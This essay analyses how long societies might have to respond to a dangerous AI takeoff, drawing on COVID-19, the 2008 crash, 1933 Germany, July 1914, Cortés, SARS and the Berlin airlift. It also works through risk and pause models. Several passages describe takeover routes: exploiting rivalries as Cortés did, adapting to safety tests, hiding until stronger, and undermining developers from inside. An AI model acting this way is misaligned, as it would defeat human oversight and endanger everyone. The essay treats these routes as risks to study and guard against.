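During the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic, AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna compared the pandemic with AI in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). The usual reasons for thinking a gradual takeoff is safer are that people could learn from the failures of weaker systems, act on warnings and agree in time that the problem was serious. Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered these same opportunities and that most institutions had wasted them.

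Many governments failed to adapt what they had learned from SARS to COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month's warning in which to buy protective equipment and expand testing. Krakovna found their failure to do so especially discouraging because these precautions were cheap and experts had long recognised the danger, whereas the danger from AI is harder to picture. In March 2020 people were still saying the virus was no worse than flu, so anyone who acted in time risked looking panicked. She concluded that unless institutions improved, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

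One reader replied that the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff, because the virus was unknown until it suddenly mattered to everyone, whereas AI would spread through the economy as visibly as cars had. Krakovna conceded that the analogy was uncertain. She said she had first thought of a takeoff lasting months, and that the response in 2020 fitted that case best, while the poor preparation before 2020 better matched a slower takeoff. She also doubted that visible AI would bring agreement. She expected some owners of household robots to worry and others to say that their robot was not trying to take over the world.

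Another reader pointed out that most institutions acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for COVID-19, but it would be fast enough if people had years to deal with AI. If they had four months, as between the memo and the point of no return in *AI 2027*, a two-month response would leave two months for the measures to work.

The same reader expected the underlying causes of misalignment to stay much the same as AI systems improved, so early solutions would still be useful. Others doubted this would hold for an unprecedented technology. They added that governments had failed in 2020 to handle problems they already understood, and the reader accepted that point.

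A better objection was that AI developers can decide not to build a dangerous system, while health officials cannot stop every new disease from appearing. However, one participant expected some companies to be as cautious as New Zealand and others to lack the will to slow down. A cautious company can do little about a rival's AI, unlike a country that can close its borders to a virus.

*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a later post about the whole pandemic, is more hopeful about the outcome, though not about governments. It advises readers to expect a middling result, with partial solutions, political quarrels and misinformation, and to give less weight to both the best and the worst outcomes. A commenter asked what would follow if humanity died in the middling outcome too. The pandemic provides no answer, because governments that handled it badly stayed in power and could do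 better the next time, which would not be true after a permanent loss of control.

Practice did help in some ways. A later comment on Krakovna's post noted that governments had generally responded faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, and suggested that smaller AI disasters might teach institutions similarly. But it also gave examples of failure, such as Canada and the UK banning travel when Omicron was already spreading within their borders.

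### Thirteen months from a frozen fund to Lehman Brothers

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors withdrawing money from three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage investments. Banks became afraid to lend to one another, and central banks lent them large sums the same day. The US Federal Reserve then cut interest rates and set up emergency lending. In March 2008 it helped JPMorgan Chase buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. These steps calmed markets for a while, but the banks' losses remained.

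Officials disagreed about whether the banks were insolvent or only short of cash, and they worried that rescuing one bank would encourage others to gamble. When Lehman Brothers was about to fail in September 2008, some officials assumed the damage would be manageable because investors had had months to prepare. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry, later listed this assumption among the reasons officials let Lehman go bankrupt on 15 September. The long warning had made them overconfident, because they assumed investors had made preparations that they had not.

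After that, a deep recession was probably unavoidable. The Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad assets. On 29 September the House rejected the bill by 228 to 205, and share prices fell by about 7% that day. Opponents on the right objected to government intervention, and those on the left to saving banks while families lost their homes. The Senate passed an amended version on 1 October, and the House followed on 3 October by 263 to 171. On 14 October the Treasury announced that it would use some of the money to put capital directly into banks, which did more to steady them than buying bad assets would have.

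Congress changed its mind about the 2008 bank bailout in four days, but only after the harm from refusing it had become visible. AI developers or governments could not count on the same correction if the first visible harm came after control was lost. The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that the crisis had been avoidable, but four of the ten members dissented, so even an official inquiry with years of evidence could not settle the causes.

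### Germany from January 1933 to August 1934

Hitler became chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933. He had tried to overthrow the government ten years earlier and openly despised democracy, so the danger was visible by the time of his appointment at the latest. But only two other Nazis sat in his cabinet, and Franz von Papen, the conservative vice-chancellor, assured friends that they would push Hitler into a corner within two months. Ian Kershaw, in his biography of Hitler, puts much of the blame on this miscalculation by conservatives.

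Events moved faster than Papen had expected. After a fire at the Reichstag, the parliament building, President Hindenburg signed a decree on 28 February suspending civil liberties. On 23 March parliament voted 444 to 94 for the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament. Police had arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and armed Nazis stood in the hall. The Social Democrats voted against the act, but the Catholic Centre Party accepted Hitler's promises and voted for it. The Social Democrats and the Communists had been the strongest potential opposition, but they distrusted each other too much to resist together.

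The Enabling Act passed 52 days after Hitler became chancellor, but President Hindenburg could still dismiss him, and the army would probably have obeyed Hindenburg. In June 1934 Papen publicly criticised the regime, and Hindenburg threatened to hand power to the army if Hitler did not restrain the SA, the party's violent paramilitary force. Hitler responded by having the SA's leaders murdered, together with some of his conservative critics. The army was pleased to lose a rival. When Hindenburg died on 2 August, Hitler took over his office and soldiers swore loyalty to him personally, after which nobody inside Germany could legally remove him.

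Germans could therefore defensibly date the point of no return to either the seventh week or the eighteenth month. The range shows that the length of the window for action may matter little to people who cannot tell whether it is still open.

### The five weeks of July 1914

A Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo on 28 June 1914. Germany promised Austria-Hungary its support on 5 and 6 July, but the Austro-Hungarian government kept its plans quiet for over two weeks, partly to wait until the French president had finished a visit to Russia. It delivered an ultimatum to Serbia on 23 July. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and by 4 August Germany, France, Russia and Britain were all at war.

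The July Crisis of 1914 lasted about five weeks, but most governments understood how serious it was only in the last week. During that week Britain proposed a conference, the German emperor suggested that Austria-Hungary stop after occupying Belgrade, and the tsar cancelled general mobilisation, then ordered it again the next day. Each government feared that its enemies would mobilise first. On 1 August the German emperor wanted to send his armies only against Russia, but his chief of staff told him that the war plan, which was built around attacking France, could not be changed.

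Historians still dispute who was responsible for the First World War. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders had knowingly risked a European war. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads the responsibility among several governments that failed to grasp what they were doing. More time would have helped the confused leaders Clark describes, but it would have done much less to restrain the leaders Fischer describes, who were willing to fight.

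The July Crisis of 1914, which lasted five weeks, is at the lower limit of the intermediate timescale. A handful of people could make all the important decisions and communicate by telegraph, but that was still not enough time to avert war.

### Cortés in Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed on the coast of Mexico in April 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers. The Aztec ruler Moctezuma soon sent them gifts and asked them to stay away from his capital, Tenochtitlan. Some of his advisers wanted to keep them out by force. The neighbouring state of Tlaxcala fought the Spaniards and then, after a dispute among its leaders, joined them against the Aztecs. Moctezuma let Cortés into the city in November, and within about a week the Spaniards had taken him hostage.

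On 30 June 1520, 14 months after Cortés landed, the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan, killing hundreds of them. The success did not last, however. Smallpox reached the city that autumn, while Cortés gathered more ships, men and local allies. He began the siege in May 1521, and the city fell on 13 August, almost 28 months after he landed.

Kokotajlo used this history in a 2020 essay that also covered Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque around the Indian Ocean. He argued that small groups had several times conquered large regions within a few years, despite starting with a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources and only moderately better technology. Cortés also had to fight another Spanish force sent to arrest him. Kokotajlo inferred that an AI system might not need an enormous lead to take over if it had somewhat better weapons and a talent for exploiting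 rivalries. He cautioned that he was not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI.

An obvious objection is that smallpox killed far more Aztecs than the Spaniards could have. Afonso's conquests partly answer this, since he had no epidemic to help him, but he mostly seized ports rather than conquering whole empires. Matthew Restall, a historian of the conquest, stresses that most of the soldiers on Cortés's side were indigenous people with their own reasons for fighting. His account weakens the claim that a small group can be powerful, but strengthens the claim that alliances matter. The Tlaxcalans were defeating an old enemy, and few of them could have foreseen who would rule afterwards. Companies and governments that used a misaligned AI against their rivals could likewise fail to foresee who would end up in control.

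### Two crises that ended well

The world had less time to respond to SARS than to many of these crises, but health workers stopped it. China reported an outbreak of severe pneumonia to WHO on 11 February 2003, after saying almost nothing about it for months. Later that month guests at a Hong Kong hotel carried the disease to Viet Nam, Singapore and Canada. Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor in Hanoi, recognised that the disease was new and later died of it. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March, and hospitals around the world began to look for cases, isolate them and trace their contacts. Chinese officials went on hiding cases in Beijing until April, when the government dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor.

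WHO announced on 5 July 2003 that the chain of SARS transmission had broken, with about 8,100 known cases and 774 deaths. The epidemic lasted only about six months, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). SARS was easier to contain because patients were most infectious when they were already seriously ill, so health workers could find most of the people likely to spread it. With COVID-19, the same methods worked in Bavaria but missed too many people elsewhere.

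The Berlin blockade involved an opponent that could plan. In 1948 American, British and French troops occupied the western sectors of Berlin, deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Soviet forces began obstructing military traffic to the city on 1 April and cut all land routes on 24 June. Some American officials thought the western powers would have to leave. The American commander in Germany, Lucius Clay, wanted to send an armed convoy through, which might have started a war. President Truman chose to supply the city by air, and the first large flights arrived on 26 June.

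The airlift did not look like a solution at first, because the planes carried far less than the roughly 4,500 tons of supplies a day that officials thought the sectors needed. By the spring of 1949 they were carrying more than that, and the Soviet Union lifted the blockade on 12 May. The Americans and British could begin the airlift within days, expand it gradually and stop it at any time, and they did not have to agree beforehand on whether Stalin would go to war.

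### The lags side by side

The table measures time from the first readable warning. A dash means that no effective response came in time, or that the crisis never reached a point of no return.

| Crisis | First readable warning | First effective response | Point of no return | Warning to response | Warning to no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | Thailand: 4 January 2020; UK: 16 March 2020 | Late January to end of February 2020 | 4 days; 76 days | 28 to 60 days |
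| Financial crisis | 9 August 2007 | 14 October 2008 | 15 September 2008 | 432 days | 403 days |
| Nazi Germany | 30 January 1933 | – | 23 March 1933 to 2 August 1934 | – | 52 to 549 days |
| July 1914 | 28 June 1914 | – | 30 July 1914 | – | 32 days |
| Mexico | April 1519 | 30 June 1520, later undone | Autumn 1520 to May 1521 | About 14 months | About 18 to 25 months |
| SARS | 11 February 2003 | 12 March 2003 | – | 29 days | – |
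| Berlin blockade | 1 April 1948 | 26 June 1948 | – | 86 days | – |

More time did not reliably produce a better result. American officials had 13 months before Lehman failed, while SARS was brought under control even though the response took a month to begin. The airlift began after 86 days and Britain's first general COVID-19 restrictions after 76, but the airlift prevented disaster while the restrictions came after the virus had spread widely. People who already had a suitable measure did better than people who had to invent one. In 2003, WHO and hospitals already knew how to isolate patients. In 2008, the Treasury had no standing power to put capital into failing banks and got it only after a panic.

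Practice mattered more than written plans in the response to COVID-19. According to the Panel, countries' scores on preparedness assessments were unrelated to how well they contained the virus, and the United States had the highest overall score on one index. Since 2011, eleven panels and commissions had published 16 reports on pandemic preparedness, and governments had carried out few of their suggestions. Thailand and Singapore had recent practice in fighting real outbreaks. For AI, this suggests that drills in which officials actually shut systems down are more useful than documents describing how they would do it.

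In most of the cases that went badly, somebody expected to control the danger by going along with it for a while. Papen thought he could use Hitler, Moctezuma let Cortés into his city, and British scientists planned for a manageable wave. They were usually experienced and often well informed, but they overestimated how much control they would keep. By the time they found out, their alternatives had become much worse.

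By the same measure, OpenAI's first training pause of 2026 came 38 days after the attack on Hugging Face began, somewhat slower than WHO's alert over SARS. It is too early to say whether the pause was effective.

### Where the comparison fails

A virus cannot plan, notice that people are watching it, hide until it is stronger or persuade a minister to wait. COVID-19 spread undetected because of its biology and the shortage of tests, and better testing would have exposed it whether or not it was about to spread further. A misaligned AI could adapt to the tests, so warnings may be less dependable with AI than with pandemics. However, a large AI system needs data centres full of specialised chips, which are easier to locate than infected people.

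Hitler and Cortés could plan, but they needed followers who could desert them, and each could be in only one place at a time. Their enemies also understood roughly what they wanted. An AI system could run many copies of itself and might have aims that nobody had guessed. But it would start without an army or legal authority, although people might give it both. Hitler and Cortés still show that people can seize control without superhuman intelligence when those who could stop them are divided.

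AI could also speed up the response. It might find signs of an attack in network records, compare the likely effects of different shutdowns or help to draft an emergency law overnight. But scientists were already working quickly in January 2020. Researchers had sequenced nearly the whole genome within three days of the Wuhan notices, and WHO published a testing protocol on 13 January. Britain's first general restrictions came nine weeks later. Faster analysis would help less when the delay comes from ministers' reluctance to accept the downsides of acting, and ministers would also need reason to trust the AI that advised them.

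The choice of cases is also biased, because people remember the warnings that came true. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a swine flu that scientists feared was related to the 1918 pandemic strain. President Ford announced a plan in March to vaccinate every American, and about 45 million people had received the vaccine by December. The response was one of the fastest to a warning on record, but the pandemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after some vaccinated people developed a rare form of paralysis.

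## Whether a tempo of months to years is the most dangerous

More time to respond does not guarantee a better result. American officials had 13 months of warning before Lehman Brothers failed, while health workers began to contain SARS within a month. Writers on AI disagree about which tempo would be the most dangerous. Many think a faster takeoff is always more dangerous, because people have less time to learn and correct their mistakes. Some think months to a few years would be worst, because rivals would have time to race and businesses to become dependent on AI, but governments would not have time to build new institutions. Some fear a slow takeoff more than a fast one, and others think speed matters less than whether people believe the warnings.

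Most of these writers compare takeoffs, not response windows, though secrecy can make the window short even in a long takeoff.

### Less time to learn and correct

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that people would have almost no chance to deliberate during a fast takeoff, so their fate would depend on preparations they had already made. In a slow takeoff, governments could try one approach after another and train new experts.

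The Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave three reasons to prefer a slow takeoff. First, safety researchers could study systems close to the dangerous ones, which might make their work several times more valuable. Much of their early work may turn out to be useless because they do not know what form advanced AI will take. Second, concern would spread through society, as it has over climate change, and might bring in hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before. Third, competitors would have time to catch up, so the outcome would depend less on whether one particular system turned against people. Cotton-Barratt and Ord were not sure, though, that having many powerful systems would be good overall.

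Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that people should push for a slow takeoff but aim their safety research at a fast one. If 100 researchers would work on safety before a fast takeoff and 10,000 before a slow one, one more researcher would add 1% to the total effort in the fast case but only 0.01% in the slow case. They counted a takeoff of days to months as fast and one of years or decades as slow, so they did not treat a tempo of months to a few years as a separate case.

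Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made a related argument in 2022 about who would do the safety work. If AI is already a large industry before it becomes dangerous, most of the work will come from companies that want their products to behave, and few of the people doing it will be motivated by extinction risk. The small community that worries about extinction can then concentrate on problems that others neglect. If AI jumps from unimportant to decisive, that community will have done most of the relevant work. Events in 2026 look more like his gradual case, since OpenAI and Anthropic have strong commercial reasons to control their agents. But companies have less reason to look for faults that their customers would never notice, such as misalignment in an AI that is biding its time.

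Extra time also means longer exposure to danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) uses a distinction from Bostrom's 2014 book between the danger per month of having a powerful system in use and the danger per step of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. If developers slow down, they take the same steps over more months, so the danger per month adds up for longer while the danger per step stays the same. Slowing down reduces the total only if safety research lowers both kinds of danger quickly enough.

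In a hypothetical example, using powerful AI adds 0.02 a month to the total hazard, and the steps from human-level AI to superintelligence add 0.5, spread evenly over the takeoff. Safety research then reduces the hazard in every later month. A total hazard of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H).

| Length of takeoff | Safety research achieves nothing | It halves the hazard every 12 months | It halves the hazard every 6 months |
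|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 46% | 41% | 36% |
| 12 months | 52% | 41% | 33% |
| 24 months | 62% | 41% | 28% |
| 36 months | 70% | 40% | 25% |

A slower takeoff is more dangerous if safety research achieves nothing, and much safer in the last column. If research halves the hazard every year, the length of the takeoff makes almost no difference.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms. In Gan's main scenario, researchers would have to cut the final system's hazard by a factor of 57 to meet a proposed limit of roughly 1% a month. At the assumed rate of progress, that would take at least 17 months even if the company used all its computing power for safety. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet the limit without delaying development by more than a year, and a rival would need only about a year to catch up.

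Extra time may also be most valuable late in a takeoff, when, the AI Futures Project thinks, mistakes are most dangerous and AI is capable enough to help with alignment. A law that held research to a fixed share of computing power would mostly add time early on. In an example from the group's *How to pace the US frontier*, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of AI takeover. The group guesses that a well-run system of risk limits could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

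### Time to race but not to build institutions

Bostrom's 2014 remarks on moderate takeoffs are an early version of the argument that a moderate tempo is the most dangerous. He thought a takeoff of months or years would give people some chance to respond, but little time to analyse the situation, test different approaches or solve hard coordination problems. They could use existing tools but not develop new political systems, surveillance regimes or security protocols. A small group of insiders might also keep the takeoff secret, which he thought much less likely in a slow one.

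He expected individuals and groups to compete for advantage, causing political and economic turmoil. This might prevent a well-planned response, but it might also allow solutions more radical than people would accept in calmer times. For example, he imagined digital workers flooding the labour market over several years, and mass protests forcing governments to guarantee everyone an income. Past crises have had both effects. The Wall Street panic of 2008 led Congress to pass a bailout it had just rejected, while in July 1914 fear of mobilising second made war harder to stop.

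*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that new treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and that superintelligence would not necessarily speed this up much. Leaders might also be unable to revise their beliefs quickly enough. On this argument, governments should settle some questions, such as the rules on autonomous weapons, before a takeoff begins, because those rules could affect how many armed drones countries build later.

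Even after governments agree to slow down, they may not have long to make the agreement durable. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled two rival countries that both pause. The follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because it could copy less as the gap closed. Because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up if it secretly resumed after a year, and only 5.7 months after two years. The longer the pause lasted, the less time the leader would have to detect cheating and respond.

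With Gan's invented values for what each country stands to gain, the agreement remains worth keeping for about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, it lasts almost 32 months, and if monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never becomes worthwhile. In the same scenario, a joint pause that held would lower the chance of catastrophe from 80% if both countries race to 27% after 12 months or 7% after 24 months. These figures assume that the first country to finish can remove the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, a 24-month pause reduces the risk only to 79%.

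### A simple model of the middle

The argument that the middle is worst combines two claims, and a short formula separates them:

*risk = g(T) × (1 − q(T))*

*T* is the length of the response window, *g* is the chance that the danger would develop fully if nobody intervened, and *q* is the chance that people respond effectively in time. All the numbers below are invented.

| Response window | Chance the danger develops, *g* | Chance of a response in time, *q* | Risk |
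|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |
| Months to a few years | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |
| Decades | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |

The risk is highest in the middle row because the danger is twice as likely to develop there as in the top row, while the chance that people fail to respond falls only from 1 to 0.8.

If *g* were 0.6 in every row, the risks would be 0.60, 0.48 and 0.12, and the shortest window would be the worst. As long as more time never makes a good response less likely, risk can peak in the middle only if *g* rises with *T*, and by a larger factor than the chance of failing to respond falls. In the example, the peak would disappear if the chance of responding in time during the middle window were above 0.5. Evidence that governments are slow is therefore not enough to show that the middle window is the worst, because slow governments would do even worse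 with less time.

There are some good reasons to expect *g* to rise with *T*. An AI system that operates for two years could build factories, recruit allies and become essential to banks and hospitals, while one that people discover after three days would have had no time to do any of these. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, close rivals cut their precautions, and a longer contest gives them more rounds in which to do it. If an overnight takeover would usually fail for lack of physical power, *g* should be low when *T* is short.

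The opposite assumption is also plausible. If AI can go from human level to far beyond it within days, it might be so capable that it needs neither factories nor allies to take over. Its developers would also have no time to correct its goals, so *g* might be highest in the shortest window. A defender of the middle position has to believe both that a very fast takeover is hard and that a year or two makes it much easier. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose fictional Sable needs power stations and human workers, accept some of this, but they do not think it would save anyone.

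The benefit of waiting decades is less controversial, provided that people use the time. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opposing views of AI risk, includes the optimistic argument that physical limits rule out a fast takeoff, so society has time to observe, debate and respond. The argument depends on *q* rising substantially as *T* grows, and on the systems not becoming impossible to remove while people are debating.

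### When a head start counts for less

One reply to Krakovna's post on the pandemic argued that a slow takeoff might be worse than a fast one. If the first powerful AI is aligned and the takeoff is fast, it can quickly get far enough ahead to stop dangerous rivals. In a slow takeoff, its head start helps it less. Keeping an AI aligned probably also makes it slower or more expensive, which gives unaligned systems an advantage. Governments would have to prevent unaligned systems, or shut them down quickly, until aligned ones had built up a lead.

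Suppose that an aligned AI has a three-month head start, but its safeguards make it 1.3 times as expensive to run as an unaligned system of the same ability. If ability per dollar doubles every month, the head start makes the aligned AI eight times as capable per dollar, or about 6.2 times after allowing for the safeguards. If it doubles only once a year, the head start is worth a factor of 1.19, and the safeguards leave the aligned AI about 8% behind its rival. The two effects cancel out when ability per dollar doubles about every eight months, and with slower progress the aligned AI loses its lead.

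This argument assumes that the first powerful AI is aligned. If it is not, a fast takeoff gives a misaligned system the decisive lead, while a slow one gives people time to catch up with it. In the fastest takeoff, the chance of a good outcome is roughly the chance that the first system is aligned. In a slower one, it depends much more on whether institutions can control many systems at once. Someone should prefer the slow takeoff if they think institutions are more likely to manage this than the first system is to be aligned. A slower takeoff could also improve the chance that the first system is aligned.

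The 1.3-fold overhead may not matter much either. If careful developers own nine-tenths of the world's AI chips, they can use safeguards that take a lot of computing power and still have far more capable systems running than anyone else. The concern is more serious if chips are widely spread and nobody is willing to shut down a dangerous competitor. Even a well-behaved AI might not solve this problem, because an AI that respects human choices might not stop people from building a worse one.

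### Whether people believe the warnings

Thailand responded to the early reports of COVID-19 far sooner than the UK did. The virus was the same, so its speed cannot explain the whole difference. Similar delays led Krakovna to doubt that a slow takeoff would be much safer.

Relatedly, Bostrom argues in his 2026 paper on timing that safety tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A company that intends to release a system regardless of the results gains little from another six months of testing.

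The formula can include belief by splitting *q* in two:

*q = b × r(T)*

Here *b* is the chance that the people in charge believe the warning, and *r* is the chance that they can respond in time if they do. The table uses the earlier values of *g* and sets *r* at 0 for a window of days, 0.25 for months to a few years, and 1 for decades.

| Response window | Risk if *b* = 0.8 | Risk if *b* = 0.4 | Risk if *b* = 0.1 |
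|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Months to a few years | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Decades | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

A belief of 0.8 gives the same risks as before. At 0.1, having decades to respond is almost as risky as having months, and riskier than having days. Belief matters most when people have plenty of time. In the middle window it changes the risk by only about 0.1, because even a government that accepts the danger will usually lack the means to act.

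These numbers support only part of the claim that speed matters less than belief. Persuading officials and preparing them work best together. If drills and ready-made legal powers raised *r* in the middle window from 0.25 to 0.75, the risk would fall from 0.48 to 0.24 when *b* is 0.8, but only from 0.59 to about 0.56 when *b* is 0.1. Thailand had both belief and recent practice, so comparing it with the UK cannot show which mattered more.

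### Bostrom's case for hurrying and then pausing

Bostrom returned to the question of timing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026), where he asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people now die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. An aligned superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing, so every year of delay also causes deaths.

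Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence permanently cut the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it at once would therefore raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%. Bostrom does not recommend accepting that much risk. At 97%, everyone would probably die immediately, and the average would be high only because of the enormous lifespans in the other 3% of cases. His later models account for risk aversion, since most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot.

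The next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay in years is

*t = (1/s) × ln[p(m₀ + s) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]*

where *p* is the risk at the start, *m₀* is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40), *m₁* is the rate with it (1/1,400), and *s* is how fast safety research reduces the risk. If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch immediately. The table applies the formula to a starting risk of 20%.

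| Yearly cut in the risk from safety research | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 20% |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 10% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1% |

The best delay is longest when research progresses at a middle rate. When research achieves little, waiting mainly means that more people die of old age, and when research is very fast, it soon finishes most of the work. A higher starting risk also lengthens the best delay. If the starting risk is 50% and research cuts it by 20% a year, the best delay would be 7.3 years.

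Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a fully capable system, because researchers can then test it directly and use it to help with their work. Before that, they can study only its weaker predecessors. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months after the system exists, fast progress for perhaps another year, and much slower progress after that. In many of his cases, the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before wide release.

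The AI Futures Project similarly thinks that the late months are the most valuable, but it wants governments to start slowing development before then. The disagreement is partly about whose interests count, since Bostrom considers only people who are already alive. In 2003 he showed that someone who also cares about all future generations could favour very long delays to reduce the risk of extinction, because losing a few decades is a small loss compared with losing everyone who might ever live. He planned to analyse this view too, but said in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had left it for later work that might never get done. Häggström called the paper's support for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

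A practical weakness of the plan is that everyone must be able to stop when continuing is most tempting. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer pause only for as long as its lead lasts, because this needs no new enforcement system and the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he accepts that leads are now only a few months, so such a pause might end before the fastest safety work was finished. For close rivals such as the United States and China, he suggests that both could temporarily suspend large training runs and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle.

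A pause before release may also start too late to prevent a loss of control. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is undermining its developer from inside before the public has heard of it. Bostrom's models treat launch as the dangerous moment, so they leave out harm done by a system that is officially still in testing. He accepts that a badly planned pause can backfire. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause later. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, progress afterwards could be more explosive than without one. A government might also exempt its military, which would then continue the work with less public oversight.

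### What would tell the positions apart

Researchers could test whether more time makes AI safer by freezing a model's abilities and measuring what each month of safety work achieves. One team could hide faults in the model for another team to find and remove. If the second team kept finding more faults each month, that would support the view that a faster tempo is more dangerous. If its success levelled off after a few weeks, a long slowdown would look less useful, at least with current methods. OpenAI's August pause did not provide this evidence, since testers still could not say whether Astra was safe.

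The argument that a tempo of months to years is the most dangerous depends on *g* rising quickly during the first year or two. Governments and researchers could check this by tracking how many essential services can no longer run without AI, how much computing power AI agents control outside their owners' supervision, and whether companies cut safety budgets as rivals catch up. So far American businesses have been slow to become dependent on AI, which weakens the argument. It would be weaker still if a government put a binding inspection system into force within a year, because that would show that people can build new institutions during an intermediate takeoff.

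For the head-start argument, the important measurement is how much alignment raises a model's price or lowers its performance. Developers could publish both figures for the same model with and without its safeguards. If the difference were 2% instead of 30%, an aligned AI with a three-month head start would keep its lead unless ability took almost nine years or longer to double, and progress that slow would make a takeoff last decades.

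Officials could run exercises to test how much doubt about the danger delays a response. One group would receive ambiguous evidence of a dangerous AI, and another would receive conclusive proof. If the second group ordered a shutdown in two days while the first spent two months arguing, the main obstacle would be convincing officials of the danger. If both groups took two months because nobody knew who had the authority to cut the power, better evidence would make little difference until officials settled that question.
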